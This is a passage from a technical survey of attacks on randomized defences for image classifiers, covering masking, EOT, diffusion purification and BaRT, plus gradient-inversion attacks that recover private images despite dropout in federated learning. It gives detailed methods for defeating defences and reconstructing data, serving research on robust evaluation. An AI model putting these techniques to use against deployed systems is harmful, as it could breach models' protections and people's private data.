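Another gap is that training makes the model's answers consistent under masking on ordinary photographs, but the argument also needs them to be consistent on altered ones. *A Mask-Based Adversarial Defense Scheme* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that a model can be consistent on ordinary images but not on altered ones. Its defence divides a CIFAR-10 image into small squares, blacks out each square with probability 3/4, classifies the result, and takes a majority vote over 20 such masks. It is nearly as accurate on ordinary images as a standard network, 82.65% against 84.18%. With changes of up to 0.015 per pixel, PGD reduced the model's accuracy to 2.30% without masks, but accuracy on the same altered images was 81.45% when Xu and colleagues put the masks back. Masking therefore changed the model's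 answer on most of the altered images.

But Xu and colleagues had built those altered images against the model with its masks switched off, so the attacker knew the weights but ignored the defence. They suggested that the number of masks an adaptive attacker would have to consider grows exponentially with the number of squares, and left the measurement to future work. With 64 squares there are $2^{64}$ masks, or about 18 billion billion. EOT doesn't need to try them all, and it beat the resizing defence with 30 draws per step out of 12,528 patterns. Whether it would also beat the grid of squares depends on whether some small change to the image fools the model under most masks, which an attack built without masks doesn't test.

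### Averaging gradients that are no use

EOT assumes that each gradient in the average carries some information. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built a defence for which this is false. They built it to see how far a standard test could go wrong rather than to protect anything.

Boytsov and colleagues tested their models with AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks. Several of its attacks follow gradients, and one, called Square, makes random changes and keeps those that help. AutoAttack's version for random models averages 20 draws per step but leaves out Square, so they added it back. Their models put a small image-cleaning network in front of an ordinary classifier. They trained the front network for at most one pass through the data, in tiny steps, so that it changed images very little. For the random version, they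 made three such models, and the system picked one at random for each query.

On 500 CIFAR-10 images, with changes limited to 8/255 per pixel, the random ensemble was 90.8% accurate under AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues then built an adaptive attack that left out the front networks. They generated altered images against the plain classifiers and fed them to the full ensemble, whose accuracy fell to 18.2%.

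Gradient attacks left a single model of the same kind 92.4% accurate, Square reduced its accuracy to 41.0%, and the adaptive attack reduced it to 15.2%. Compared with that model, random selection among three models raised accuracy by about 50 percentage points against the standard package. Against the adaptive attack it raised accuracy by only 3 points, which is within the margin of error. The front network had already made the gradients useless, and averaging 20 of them did not help. Randomness then disabled Square, the one attack in the package that had been working, because random selection makes it hard to distinguish a change that helped from a switch to a different model.

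Two results were warning signs. These models kept some accuracy even when the attacker could set every pixel to any value, and attacks without gradients did better than attacks with them. It is unclear why a front network with good derivatives has this effect.

AutoAttack can work well against random ensembles. When Boytsov and colleagues combined three classifiers of different designs, with light adversarial training and no front networks, PGD with one draw per step left 64% accuracy and AutoAttack left 29%, close to the 30% average of the three models attacked one by one. Averaging seems to have helped the attack a great deal here, because an image that fools one kind of network may not fool another. But *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found AutoAttack ineffective against random image transformations, partly because it looks for images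 that the model misclassifies once, whereas the attacker needs images that the model misclassifies on average.

### Diffusion purification in 2025 and 2026

The random input defences that researchers have debated most in recent years use noise instead of masks. Diffusion purification adds random noise to an image to drown out small malicious changes, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a generative network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. The model removes the noise in many small steps, most of which add fresh randomness. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

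This makes attacks difficult because, as *DiffAttack* (2023) explains, gradients can vanish or explode on the way back through so many steps, storing all the steps takes a lot of memory, and every run gives a different result. Early tests saved memory by approximating the gradient. DiffPure, the best-known defence of this kind, reported 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed the gradient exactly. Their method stores only the image and the random noise at each step, then recomputes each step when the backward pass reaches it. This takes about twice as long, but the graphics card needs no more memory for 1,500 steps than for a few. They compared exact gradients with BPDA, averaging 20 draws per step in both cases, over 100 steps on 510 images. The table gives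 the accuracy that remained:

| Purifier | BPDA | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| Diffusion with discrete steps | 76.5% | 35.5% |
| Energy-based model (1,500 small random corrections) | 49.8% | 6.1% |

The attacker's knowledge and the number of draws are the same across each row, so the difference comes from the quality of the gradients. BPDA was good enough to defeat pixel repair in 2018, but here it made DiffPure look twice as robust as it was. With exact gradients, DiffPure's robust accuracy on ImageNet was 22% with one classifier and 34% with another, compared with the 40.9% and 44.4% its developers had reported.

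Averaging exact gradients has since become a common standard. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes a new purifier, notes that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences. The paper's own test uses 200 steps with 20 draws each, or 4,000 backward passes through the purifier per image. Such tests take a lot of computation. A successful one in *Keep It Real* (2025), which started from 64 images, took two days on two high-end graphics cards.

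Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging over all draws can weaken an attack. If the gradients for different draws point in conflicting directions, their average may be a poor guide to any of them, and the attacker does better to concentrate on the draws that are easiest to exploit. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) offers evidence of a related problem. Researchers fixed the purifier's noise at one draw, built altered images for that draw, and tested them on another. The remaining accuracy was about the same as in published tests where the noise was left to vary. The averaged gradient was only slightly more similar to the true gradient for a given draw than another draw's gradient was. On this account, part of DiffPure's remaining 42% is real protection that comes from the attacker not knowing the noise in advance.

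The strength of that protection depends on how often the attacker can try. If a system draws new noise for each query, an attacker can resubmit the same image and get another chance each time. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) attribute the apparent strength of diffusion purification to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purify each altered image only once. They also prove that a gradient attack on the full system mainly acts on the diffusion model, steering it towards outputs that the classifier gets wrong, so the purifier itself produces the adversarial image. When they allowed for randomness and resubmission, they found that the defence collapsed.

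*TARO* (2026) also introduces an attack that makes smooth, broad changes to an image instead of limiting the change to each pixel. It reports that the attack leaves two standard purifiers, one of them a version of DiffPure, with 0.0% accuracy. These numbers aren't comparable with those under the 8/255 limit because the threat model is different, but a denoiser has particular trouble removing changes that look like natural variation. *TARO* also reports that its own new purifier held up much better against the same attack. That result, like DiffPure's 70.64%, comes from the defence's own developers.

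## Why changing masks can stop an attack from converging

An attack that follows gradients has converged when further steps hardly change its image. With a new mask at every step, the image may keep changing indefinitely or settle on one that doesn't help the attacker. This can happen because the gradients are too noisy, the masks have changed the function that the attack minimises, the attacker is averaging over masks that played no part in producing the target, or some pixels receive no gradient. Using more masks per step reduces the noise and usually fills in the missing gradients, but it doesn't correct a changed function or the wrong choice of masks. A tester who only adds masks can therefore conclude that a defence is strong when the attack failed because of one of these two errors.

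### Noisy gradients

Close to its minimum, a smooth loss usually looks like a parabola. Let the loss be $\tfrac12 h x^2$, where $x$ is one pixel's distance from its best value and $h$ is the curvature. (An attacker who wants to raise a loss can flip the sign.) The exact gradient is $hx$, but each mask adds a random error $\xi$ with mean zero and variance $v$. With step size $s$, the attack becomes

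$$x_{t+1} = x_t - s(hx_t + \xi_t) = (1 - sh)\,x_t - s\,\xi_t.$$

Each step shrinks the old error and adds a new one. In the long run the two effects balance, so the variance $V$ of $x$ satisfies $V = (1-sh)^2V + s^2v$, which gives

$$V = \frac{s\,v}{h(2 - sh)}.$$

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, derive this formula for neural network training, where the noise comes from random batches of data. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, had already proved a version for many variables. If $sh$ exceeds 2, each step overshoots by more than the last and the search diverges.

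With $h=1$, $s=0.1$ and $v=4$, the spread $V$ is about 0.21. The pixel typically stays about 0.46 away from its best value, no matter how long the attack runs. Averaging 16 masks per step cuts $v$ to 0.25 and the spread to about 0.013, which reduces the typical distance to 0.11.

Dividing the step size by 16 has nearly the same effect as averaging gradients over 16 masks, but the attack then needs more steps. Reducing the error to 1% of its starting value takes 44 steps with 16 masks each, or 704 gradients. With one mask per step and the smaller step size, it takes 735 steps, and so 735 gradients. This explains why Gao and colleagues found that long attacks with small steps can do without averaging.

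Real losses are not parabolas, but the problem remains. Take any smooth loss with curvature at most $H$. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the loss at the start and its lowest possible value, and let $G_T$ be the expected squared length of the gradient, averaged over the first $T$ steps. Hu and colleagues give the standard bound:

$$G_T \le \frac{2\Delta}{sT} + Hsv.$$

Taking more steps shrinks the first term but not the second, which shrinks only with smaller steps or less noise. Tramèr and colleagues note that restarting from new random points is also typically not enough when the individual steps don't account for the randomness.

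An attacker can instead start with large steps and make them smaller. In the example, steps that start at 0.05 and shrink roughly in proportion to $1/t$ reduce the spread to 0.004 after 1,000 gradients. If the steps shrink too fast, the attack stops moving before it converges. A step size that starts at 0.1 and falls by 10% each time never removes the last 36% of the starting error, even though the image looks as if it has converged. Hu and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they trained a large image generator. Shrinking the steps late in training improved the results from four of five starting points and slightly worsened them from the fifth.

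Averaging the images from successive steps requires no extra gradients. A moving average that gives each new image a weight of 1% would reduce the spread in the example from 0.21 to 0.018. But if the loss is steeper on one side of its minimum than on the other, the average can settle slightly off the minimum.

Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, speeds up the approach but doesn't reduce this spread. According to Liu and colleagues' formula, momentum of 0.9 raises it from 0.21 to about 2.05 at the same step size. The attacker has to cut the step size tenfold to get back to 0.20.

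PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, which noise from the random masks can flip. Suppose that a pixel's average gradient is 0.2 and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 2. A single mask then gives the right sign 54% of the time, and an average over 16 masks gives it 66% of the time. Plain PGD moves the pixel by the full $\alpha$ whether the sign is right or wrong, so a pixel with a weak average gradient mostly goes back and forth.

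### A changed objective

Masks also change the loss that the attack minimises on average. Take a linear model whose output is $\sum_i w_i x_i$, and suppose that the attacker wants an output of $t$. A mask keeps each pixel with probability $q$, independently of the others, so $m_i$ is 1 or 0. The average squared error is the squared error of the average output plus the variance of the output:

$$\mathbb{E}_m\Big[\Big(\sum_i m_i w_i x_i - t\Big)^2\Big] = \Big(q\sum_i w_i x_i - t\Big)^2 + q(1-q)\sum_i (w_i x_i)^2.$$

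The last term is a penalty on large contributions from single pixels, because losing such a pixel would change the output a lot.

Suppose there are two pixels, both weights are 1, the target is 1 and $q = 0.5$. Without masks, any two values that add up to 1 hit the target exactly. With masks, the average squared error is lowest when each pixel is $2/3$. The four possible masks then give outputs of $0$, $2/3$, $2/3$ and $4/3$, and the average squared error is $1/3$. Without a mask, the same image gives $4/3$, which is a third above the target. Many systems divide the surviving values by $q$ to keep the average output the same. In that case the best pixels are $1/3$ each, and the unmasked output is $2/3$, a third below the target.

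Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the system under attack uses masks. If it masks every query, $2/3$ is the right answer, because the image has to do well on average under masks. If the finished model uses no masks, as with random erasing during training, the attacker is solving the wrong problem. Using more masks per step then makes the solution more precise but doesn't correct the problem being solved.

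Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, separated the noise from the changed objective in neural networks. For dropout on one layer with activations $a_i$, rescaled by $1/q$, their approach gives an approximate penalty of

$$\frac{1-q}{2q}\sum_i a_i^2\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial a_i^2}.$$

The penalty is therefore largest where the activations are large and the loss curves sharply. In a network with little curvature, masks add noise but hardly change the objective.

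Wei and colleagues trained language models with the gradient averaged over $k$ dropout masks per step, which divides the variance of the dropout noise by $k$ and leaves the expected objective unchanged. Larger values of $k$ made the models worse on new text. When they put the missing noise back into a model trained with four masks, it performed like one trained with a single mask, so the noise had been helping. An attacker usually wants less noise, but can use the same method to measure its effect. If the attacker varies the number of masks and keeps the masking distribution the same, any change in the result comes from the noise.

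A defence can also shift the objective on purpose. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a fixed distortion of the objective against attackers who can see only a model's scores. Averaging repeated queries removes random errors but not a fixed bias, which is the same in every query. In the paper's own tests, the defence resisted EOT better than a rival defence that scales the scores at random.

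### A target made with one mask

Suppose a participant in federated learning has two private pixels, 0.8 and 0.2, hides each independently with probability one half, and sends the sum of what remains. This time the mask hides only the second pixel, so the message is 0.8. An attacker who averages over masks faces the same problem as before, with a target of 0.8, and reconstructs both pixels as about 0.53. An attacker who knows the mask recovers the first pixel exactly but learns nothing about the second.

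However many masks the attacker averages over, the answer stays wrong, because the averaged loss treats the two pixels alike even though the message depended on only one of them. The averaged loss cannot fall below about 0.21, while the loss under the true mask can reach zero. The same problem can occur when a hospital sends a gradient computed with a single dropout mask.

Averaging can be reasonable, however, if the attacker holds many messages about the same pixels, each made with a new mask. The masks the attacker samples then resemble the ones the participant used.

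### Pixels without a gradient

If a mask hides pixel $i$, the model's output doesn't depend on it. Writing $z = m \odot x$ for the masked image, in which each pixel is multiplied by its entry in the mask,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = m_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i},$$

which is zero whenever $m_i = 0$. With one mask per step and a keep probability of 0.1, a pixel gets a gradient at one step in ten on average, and 12% of pixels still have none after 20 steps. A long attack reaches them all eventually. A static mask never reveals the pixels it hides, so averaging can't help there.

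Masks that hide whole blocks cover some parts of an image more often than others. A 4×4 square placed at random so that it fits completely inside an 8×8 image has 25 possible positions. It covers a given corner pixel in only one of them, but it covers each of the four central pixels in 16. The centre, where the face usually is in a portrait, therefore gets a gradient at 36% of steps, while the corners get one at 96%.

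These gaps do less harm to attacks that search through a generator. The gradient adjusts the generator's input $z$ (here the list of random numbers, not the masked image), and changing $z$ alters the whole face, including the hidden part. But the loss at that step doesn't measure whether the hidden part has got better or worse.

### Telling the causes apart

The four causes often occur together, and a flat loss curve looks much the same in each case. Changing one part of the attack at a time can distinguish them.

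| Test | Result to look for | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Use 16 times as many masks per step | The image moves about a quarter as much | Noise |
| Make the steps smaller towards the end | The image settles and the average loss improves | Noise |
| Reuse one fixed set of masks throughout | The image settles, though it didn't with new masks | Noise |
| Measure the loss without masks as the attack runs | The masked loss falls while the unmasked loss flattens or rises | A changed objective |
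| Make a target with a known mask, then attack it with that mask and with averaging | Only the attack with the known mask succeeds | A target made with one mask |
| Count how often each pixel gets a gradient | Some areas have low counts and barely change | Missing gradients |
| Compare the gradients from different masks | They agree, but the attack still fails | A changed objective or the wrong masks |

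Reusing a fixed set of masks follows Carlini and colleagues' advice to fix the randomness until the attack works. With small enough steps, the attack should converge. If it doesn't, the fault is probably in the gradient or the code. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) goes further and recommends that anyone who proposes a random defence also evaluate a deterministic counterpart.

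The tester still has to confirm any success on new masks. *Stochastic Security* (2020) reports that attackers and defenders typically use about 10 to 30 draws, but that its own defence needed about 150 before the averaged prediction was stable enough to judge.

To check the gradient itself, the tester can move the image a tiny distance $\eta$ in some direction $u$ and compare the change in the loss with the computed gradient:

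$$\frac{L(x+\eta u) - L(x-\eta u)}{2\eta} \approx u \cdot \nabla L(x).$$

Both losses must use the same masks. If the loss varies between masks with a standard deviation of 0.1 and $\eta$ is 0.001, drawing separate masks for each loss adds an error of about 71 to the left-hand side, which would be far larger than any realistic slope.

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of agreement between gradients. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. It is best to compare gradients in pairs, because comparing each one with the sample average overstates agreement. The average includes the gradient being compared, so ten unrelated gradients of equal length each have a cosine of about 0.32 with their average.

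Many developers report how accuracy falls as the attack gets longer. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) did this for a random defence on CIFAR-10 and found a steady fall, which it took as a sign that the gradients were informative. AutoAttack's version for random models left 76.6% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for Square, which uses no gradients. The paper also counted the gradient attack's greater success in the defence's favour. Both results suggest that the gradients were informative, but they are little evidence that the attack converged. An attack slowed by noise produces the same steady fall, and Boytsov and colleagues found that randomness hampers Square as well. The paper sensibly does not treat 76.6% as the worst case.

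### The barrage of random transforms

The most thorough study of a stalled attack tests the barrage of random transforms (BaRT), a defence that applies randomly chosen image transformations in random order before classifying. Two of the transformations in the study are masks. One blacks out a box of random size and position, and the other sets scattered pixels to zero. BaRT's developers had reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, allowing the attacker to change each pixel by up to 16/255.

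They began with the gradients. Some of BaRT's transformations have no useful derivative, so its developers had trained a small neural network to imitate each one and computed gradients through the imitations. This is a form of BPDA. Sitawarin and colleagues compared it with other ways of getting a gradient, using EOT and 40 steps each time. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

| Gradient | Nearly all transformations (26) | Differentiable ones only (21) |
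|---|---|---|
| Through the imitations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| As if the transformations did nothing | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, imitations elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact throughout | – | 26.1% |

Without an attack, the two versions were 88.1% and 87.4% accurate. Using the imitations worked less well than pretending the transformations weren't there. Each output pixel of an imitation network depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network couldn't reproduce cropping, which moves pixels much further. Sitawarin and colleagues also trained the imitations on clean images, but in the attack each one received an image that other transformations had already altered. With ten transformations in a row, one bad imitation could spoil the whole gradient. The imitations' outputs were close to the real ones, with a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel, but close outputs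 don't guarantee close derivatives. The resulting error in the gradient is a bias, so averaging over more draws wouldn't have removed it.

Sitawarin and colleagues then removed the problem by using only differentiable transformations. To make the defence as strong as they could, they used an automatic search to tune the strength and frequency of each transformation. The final version for Imagenette applies up to 14 of 18 types, including the random black box, and averages the predicted probabilities over 20 draws. Its accuracy was 89.0% without an attack, 85.5% under AutoAttack with EOT, 70.8% under ordinary EOT, and 6.3% under their own attack.

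They had made four changes to ordinary EOT:

- In the loss, they replaced cross-entropy, the usual training loss, with the gap between the highest score of any wrong class and the score of the right class, using scores averaged over the draws.
- In the gradient, they halved the part that passes through the main layers of each block of the network. This gives more weight to the part that takes the shortcut around them.
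- In the optimiser, they combined six momentum terms with different memory lengths, a method called AggMo.
- In the sampling, they used the same transformation types in the same order for all draws within a step, and varied only the rest.

The optimiser made the largest difference. With the new loss and gradient but no momentum, accuracy fell only to 51%. AggMo without the new loss and gradient lowered it to 23%, though much more slowly than the full attack. Sharing the order of transformations alone lowered accuracy under ordinary EOT from 70.8% to 51.4%.

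Sitawarin and colleagues attribute these gains to lower gradient variance. They measured the variance of the gradients' signs, along with cosine similarity and the share of matching signs. All three measures gave similar results, with gradients agreeing more in the stronger attacks. Ordinary EOT had the highest variance, and the new loss combined with the new gradient had the lowest.

Variance can't be the whole explanation. More draws per step should reduce noise, but they didn't help ordinary EOT, which with 200 steps left 74.8% accuracy with 5 draws and 76.1% with 20. With the new loss, the same increase in draws lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 62.5%. A likely reason is that cross-entropy has almost no gradient when the model is confidently right, so ordinary EOT pushes hardest on the draws that already fool the model and hardly at all on those that don't. Adding draws doesn't fix this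 flaw in the objective. The new loss does, by giving each draw equal weight. However, every attack except ordinary EOT also shared the order of transformations, which may explain part of the difference.

The result for the shared order is also odd because the measured variance fell only from 0.97 to 0.94. Signs are +1 or −1, so a variance of 1 means they are equally likely to be either. If all pixels were alike, agreement would rise from about 59% to 62%, which seems small for a 19-point drop in accuracy. The measurement also covers only draws within one step. If the order changes from step to step, sharing it makes the averaged gradient vary more over the whole run. Perhaps each step makes better progress against a single order, and this helps the attack more than the extra variation between steps hurts it, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

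Momentum combines gradients from different steps without changing the gradients themselves, so their variance can't explain what it added. With a momentum of 0.99, each update in effect combines gradients from about the last 100 steps, or about 1,000 draws at ten per step. Momentum also avoids PGD's fixed step length. A pixel hardly moves where the signs keep changing, because they cancel out, but its movement builds up where they agree slightly more often than not. Momentum had no such advantage on the parabola because the parabola describes the end of a search, and these attacks were still far from the end. The full attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levelled off.

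The changes mattered much less on CIFAR-10, where a tuned defence kept 33.8% accuracy under ordinary EOT and 29.9% under the new attack. A standard attack that is weak on one data set may therefore not be equally weak on another.

Slow convergence also affects adversarial training, which needs a strong attack for every batch of images. Sitawarin and colleagues retrained the defence with 50 steps of their attack. On Imagenette, the defence's accuracy under the full attack rose only from 6.3% to 8.7%. On CIFAR-10 it reached 41.3%, below the 45.3% of an adversarially trained network without random transformations.

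### Training gradients to disagree

If agreement between gradients helps attackers, a developer can try to remove it. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, put a set of four small filters in front of a classifier. They trained the filters to keep its predictions the same while making the gradients through different filters point in unrelated directions. Their measure of agreement between two gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$ is the squared cosine,

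$$\Gamma = \left(\frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}\right)^2.$$

With changes of up to 4/255 per pixel on ImageNet, 40 steps of PGD with EOT reduced one network's accuracy from 84.7% to 53.8%. Without the training terms that push the gradients apart, the same attack reduced accuracy to 3.7%. The terms may leave the filters with few shared weaknesses, or the shared weaknesses may still exist but take longer to find.

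The theory behind the defence doesn't help us choose between them. Guesmi and Shafique's theorem concerns an image altered against one filter and then tried on the others, whereas an EOT attacker works against all the filters together. With only four filters, the attacker can avoid sampling noise by computing every gradient and averaging them exactly. The attacker still has to find a direction that works against all four, and 40 steps may be too few. The attack on BaRT would have looked weak if stopped that early. Even with an improved loss and gradient, and ten draws per step, it left accuracy at 80.1% after 50 steps, compared with 51.7% after 800.

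Guesmi and Shafique also checked their gradients against small movements of the image, correctly using the same random draws on both sides. They reported median mismatches of 0.005 to 0.008 and concluded that the gradients were informative. But they moved the image in random directions, and their gradients had a median length of only 1.67. For a colour image of 224×224 pixels, which has 150,528 numbers, the slope in a random direction would be about 0.004. The mismatches are at least as large as that slope, so the check can't distinguish a right gradient from a wrong one. Moving along the gradient itself would be more informative, because the slope there should equal the gradient's length.

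### Noise against an attacker without gradients

Randomness can also stall attacks that don't use gradients. *From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a black-box model inversion attack on face recognisers. The attack first trains a local copy of the target model on 2,500 queries and attacks the copy. It then improves the resulting face with about 1,000 more queries to the real model, making random changes and keeping those that raise the score.

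Li and colleagues included MID among the defences they tried. It limits how much a model's output reveals about its input and adds random noise, not masks, at prediction time. The noise severely disrupted the final search, and they believe it made it hard for the search to converge. Against MID, they reported only the result of attacking the local copy.

Noise can stop the search from converging by hiding which of two faces is better. Suppose that a change improves the true score by 0.1, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 affects each query. The better face then gets the higher score only 56% of the time. The search also keeps whichever face has scored best so far, so one score inflated by noise can preserve a poor face for a long time. Averaging 25 queries for each face raises the 56% to 76%, but increases the number of queries from 1,000 to 25,000. Li and colleagues mention a price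 of $0.001 or more per call for commercial face recognition, so 25,000 queries would cost at least $25 per person. The provider could also notice so many similar requests more easily.

White-box inversion still worked against two networks protected by MID. An established white-box attack had an attack accuracy of 93.9% on one and 83.7% on the other over 49 people, while three black-box attacks had between 4.1% and 18.4%. With a generator trained on a more varied set of faces, the white-box attack reached 100% and 91.8%. The private information was therefore still in the models, and MID mainly made it harder to find without gradients.

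It is unclear how much of this was due to the noise, because black-box attacks also did badly against defences that add no noise at prediction time. Against one that only changes the labels used in training, the white-box attack reached 87.8% on the first network, while the black-box attacks reached between 4.1% and 30.6%. Li and colleagues also didn't try averaging repeated queries, which has worked against noise elsewhere. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), Square with averaged queries succeeded on almost 80% of images against one random-noise defence and 70% against two others. Those attacks searched for adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, which is much easier than reconstructing a face, so averaging might still take too many queries against MID.

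## Recovering a mask that was drawn once: dropout in federated learning

A gradient computed with dropout depends on masks that the participant drew only once, so an attacker should try to recover those masks instead of averaging. Engineers use dropout to keep networks from memorising their training data, and many networks already include it, so using it as a privacy defence would often require no code changes.

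A dropout layer takes the activations $z$ of the layer before it and passes on

$$\frac{1}{1-p}\; z \odot \psi.$$

Each entry of the mask $\psi$ is 0 with probability $p$, the dropout rate, and 1 otherwise. Dividing by $1-p$ keeps the average size of the activations the same. Each image gets its own set of masks.

Zheng (2021), in *Dropout against Deep Leakage from Gradients*, proposed adding a dropout layer before the classifier in LeNet, a small image network. Zheng attacked the modified network with an improved version of Zhu and colleagues' gradient matching, using images from CIFAR-10. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the reconstruction had not converged to a small error after 5,800 steps.

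This is weak evidence for dropout, because the attack was also failing without it. The error was 0.533 without dropout and 0.612 with it. If Zheng measured pixels on the usual scale from 0 to 1, both results were worse than a plain mid-grey picture, which would have had an error of at most 0.5. The error also didn't rise steadily with the dropout rate, falling from 0.598 at a rate of 0.3 to 0.584 at 0.4. Zheng warned that an attacker could still recover parts of the image and the exact label, and recommended cryptography for sensitive data.

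### The ordinary attack, with and without the true masks

Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2022) ran a much more informative test in *Dropout is NOT All You Need to Prevent Gradient Leakage*. They gave an ordinary gradient-matching attack the correct labels and up to 20,000 steps, and it worked almost perfectly on some networks without dropout. They attacked 128 images, each from the gradient of a single training step, and scored the results by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local structure. SSIM is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and close to 0 for an unrelated image.

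An attacker who has the weights but not the masks can compute a gradient to match against the participant's in two ways. They can leave dropout on and draw new masks at every attack step, but then the attack's direction keeps changing. Or they can switch dropout off, which makes the gradient stable but wrong, because the participant's network had some neurons dropped. Scheliga and colleagues give one score for the ordinary attack, without separating the two options.

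They then gave the attacker the participant's true masks and changed nothing else. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for a simple fully connected network and a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another.

| Network | Dropout rate | Model accuracy | SSIM, ordinary attack | SSIM, true masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0 | 54.7% | 1.00 | – |
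| Fully connected | 0.25 | 52.5% | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Fully connected | 0.50 | 38.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Fully connected | 0.75 | 27.1% | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Vision transformer | 0 | 64.5% | 0.87 | – |
| Vision transformer | 0.25 | 70.8% | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| Vision transformer | 0.50 | 67.0% | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Vision transformer | 0.75 | 45.1% | 0.00 | 0.95 |

For the transformer, a dropout rate of 0.25 looked like an ideal defence because it made the model more accurate and the ordinary attack recovered only noise. A stronger attack, designed for transformers but ignoring the masks, also failed. In a preliminary test on ten images, its score fell from 0.97 without dropout to 0.03 at a rate of only 0.1.

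An attacker who knew the true masks could reconstruct the image almost completely, so the image was still in the gradient and the protection came from keeping the masks secret. This attacker did slightly better than one facing no dropout. Scheliga and colleagues explain that the true masks automatically put the zeros in the right places, which leaves fewer gradient values to match.

A theoretical result in *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* (2024) is consistent with this. Dropout at rate $p$ makes a two-layer network with $m$ hidden neurons behave roughly like one with $(1-p)m$, so an attacker who knows which neurons remain is attacking a narrower network. At a rate of 0.25, for example, a layer of 512 neurons acts like one of 384.

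### What one gradient reveals

The fully connected network shows how little dropout can remove. Its first layer multiplies the image $x$ by a table of weights $W$. For a single image, the gradient for the weight that connects pixel $j$ to neuron $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{kj}} = \psi_k\,\delta_k\,x_j,$$

where $\delta_k$ is how strongly the loss would respond to neuron $k$ if the mask kept it. If the mask drops the neuron, the whole row is zero. If it keeps the neuron, the row is a copy of the image multiplied by one number. A single surviving neuron is therefore enough to reveal the image up to a constant factor, and at a rate of 0.75 about 128 of the 512 survive. The fall from 0.98 to 0.78 in the table is thus probably a failure of the search, because the missing rows take almost no information with them.

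Dropout can even help an attacker who calculates the image directly in this way. With several images in a batch, each row is a weighted sum of all of them. Dropout gives each image its own mask, so some neurons are on for only one image, and their rows show that image alone. With four images and a rate of 0.5, this happens for $4 \times 0.5^4$, or a quarter, of the neurons. Scheliga and colleagues cite a finding by Enthoven and Al-Ars that dropout after the first fully connected layer made such calculations more successful on larger batches.

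The rows of zeros also reveal the mask, much as the zeros did in the earlier 20-entry example. This works only for a single image and for activation functions that don't produce zeros of their own. Scheliga and colleagues tried starting their search from masks read off this way, but saw no clear benefit. At a dropout rate of 0.25, the fully connected network scored 0.96 when the search started from these masks and 0.95 when it started from random ones.

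In a transformer, most masks leave no such trace. The small transformer in these tests splits a CIFAR-10 image into 64 patches, adds a summary position, and draws a separate mask for each of the 65 positions. The gradient sums the contributions from all positions, so a neuron's row is usually zero only if all 65 masks dropped that neuron. An attacker therefore needs another way to find these masks.

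### The Dropout Inversion Attack

Scheliga and colleagues' solution is to treat the masks as unknowns, like the pixels. Their Dropout Inversion Attack starts from a random image $x'$ and a random set of masks $\Psi$. It then matches gradients in the usual way, but each step adjusts the masks as well as the image:

$$\min_{x',\,y',\,\Psi}\; D\big(\nabla_\theta L(F_\Psi(x'), y'),\, g\big) + \lambda\,\Omega(\Psi).$$

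Here $F_\Psi$ is the network with masks $\Psi$, $g$ is the gradient the attacker received, and $D$ is the distance between the two gradients. The attack also keeps the usual penalty on noisy images. Gradient descent needs quantities that can change gradually, so the attacker lets each mask entry take any value from 0 to 1. When Scheliga and colleagues rounded the entries to 0 or 1, the search became unstable.

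The last term uses the masking distribution directly. The dropout rate is part of the network's design, so an attacker who follows Kerckhoffs's rule knows it. If mask $i$ has $n_i$ entries, the term is

$$\Omega(\Psi) = \sum_i \left|\, p - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_k \psi_{i,k}\Big) \right|,$$

which penalises masks that hide too much or too little. A random mask rarely strays far from its rate. Over 512 neurons at a rate of 0.25, it hides between 21% and 29% of them about 95% of the time. EOT uses the distribution to average over many masks, whereas this attack uses it to narrow down one guess. The term doesn't say which neurons are missing, and a mask with every entry at 0.75 would satisfy it perfectly. The attacker has to get the rest from the gradient.

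These are the results for single images:

| Network and data | Dropout rate | Ordinary attack, no dropout | Ordinary attack | Dropout Inversion Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
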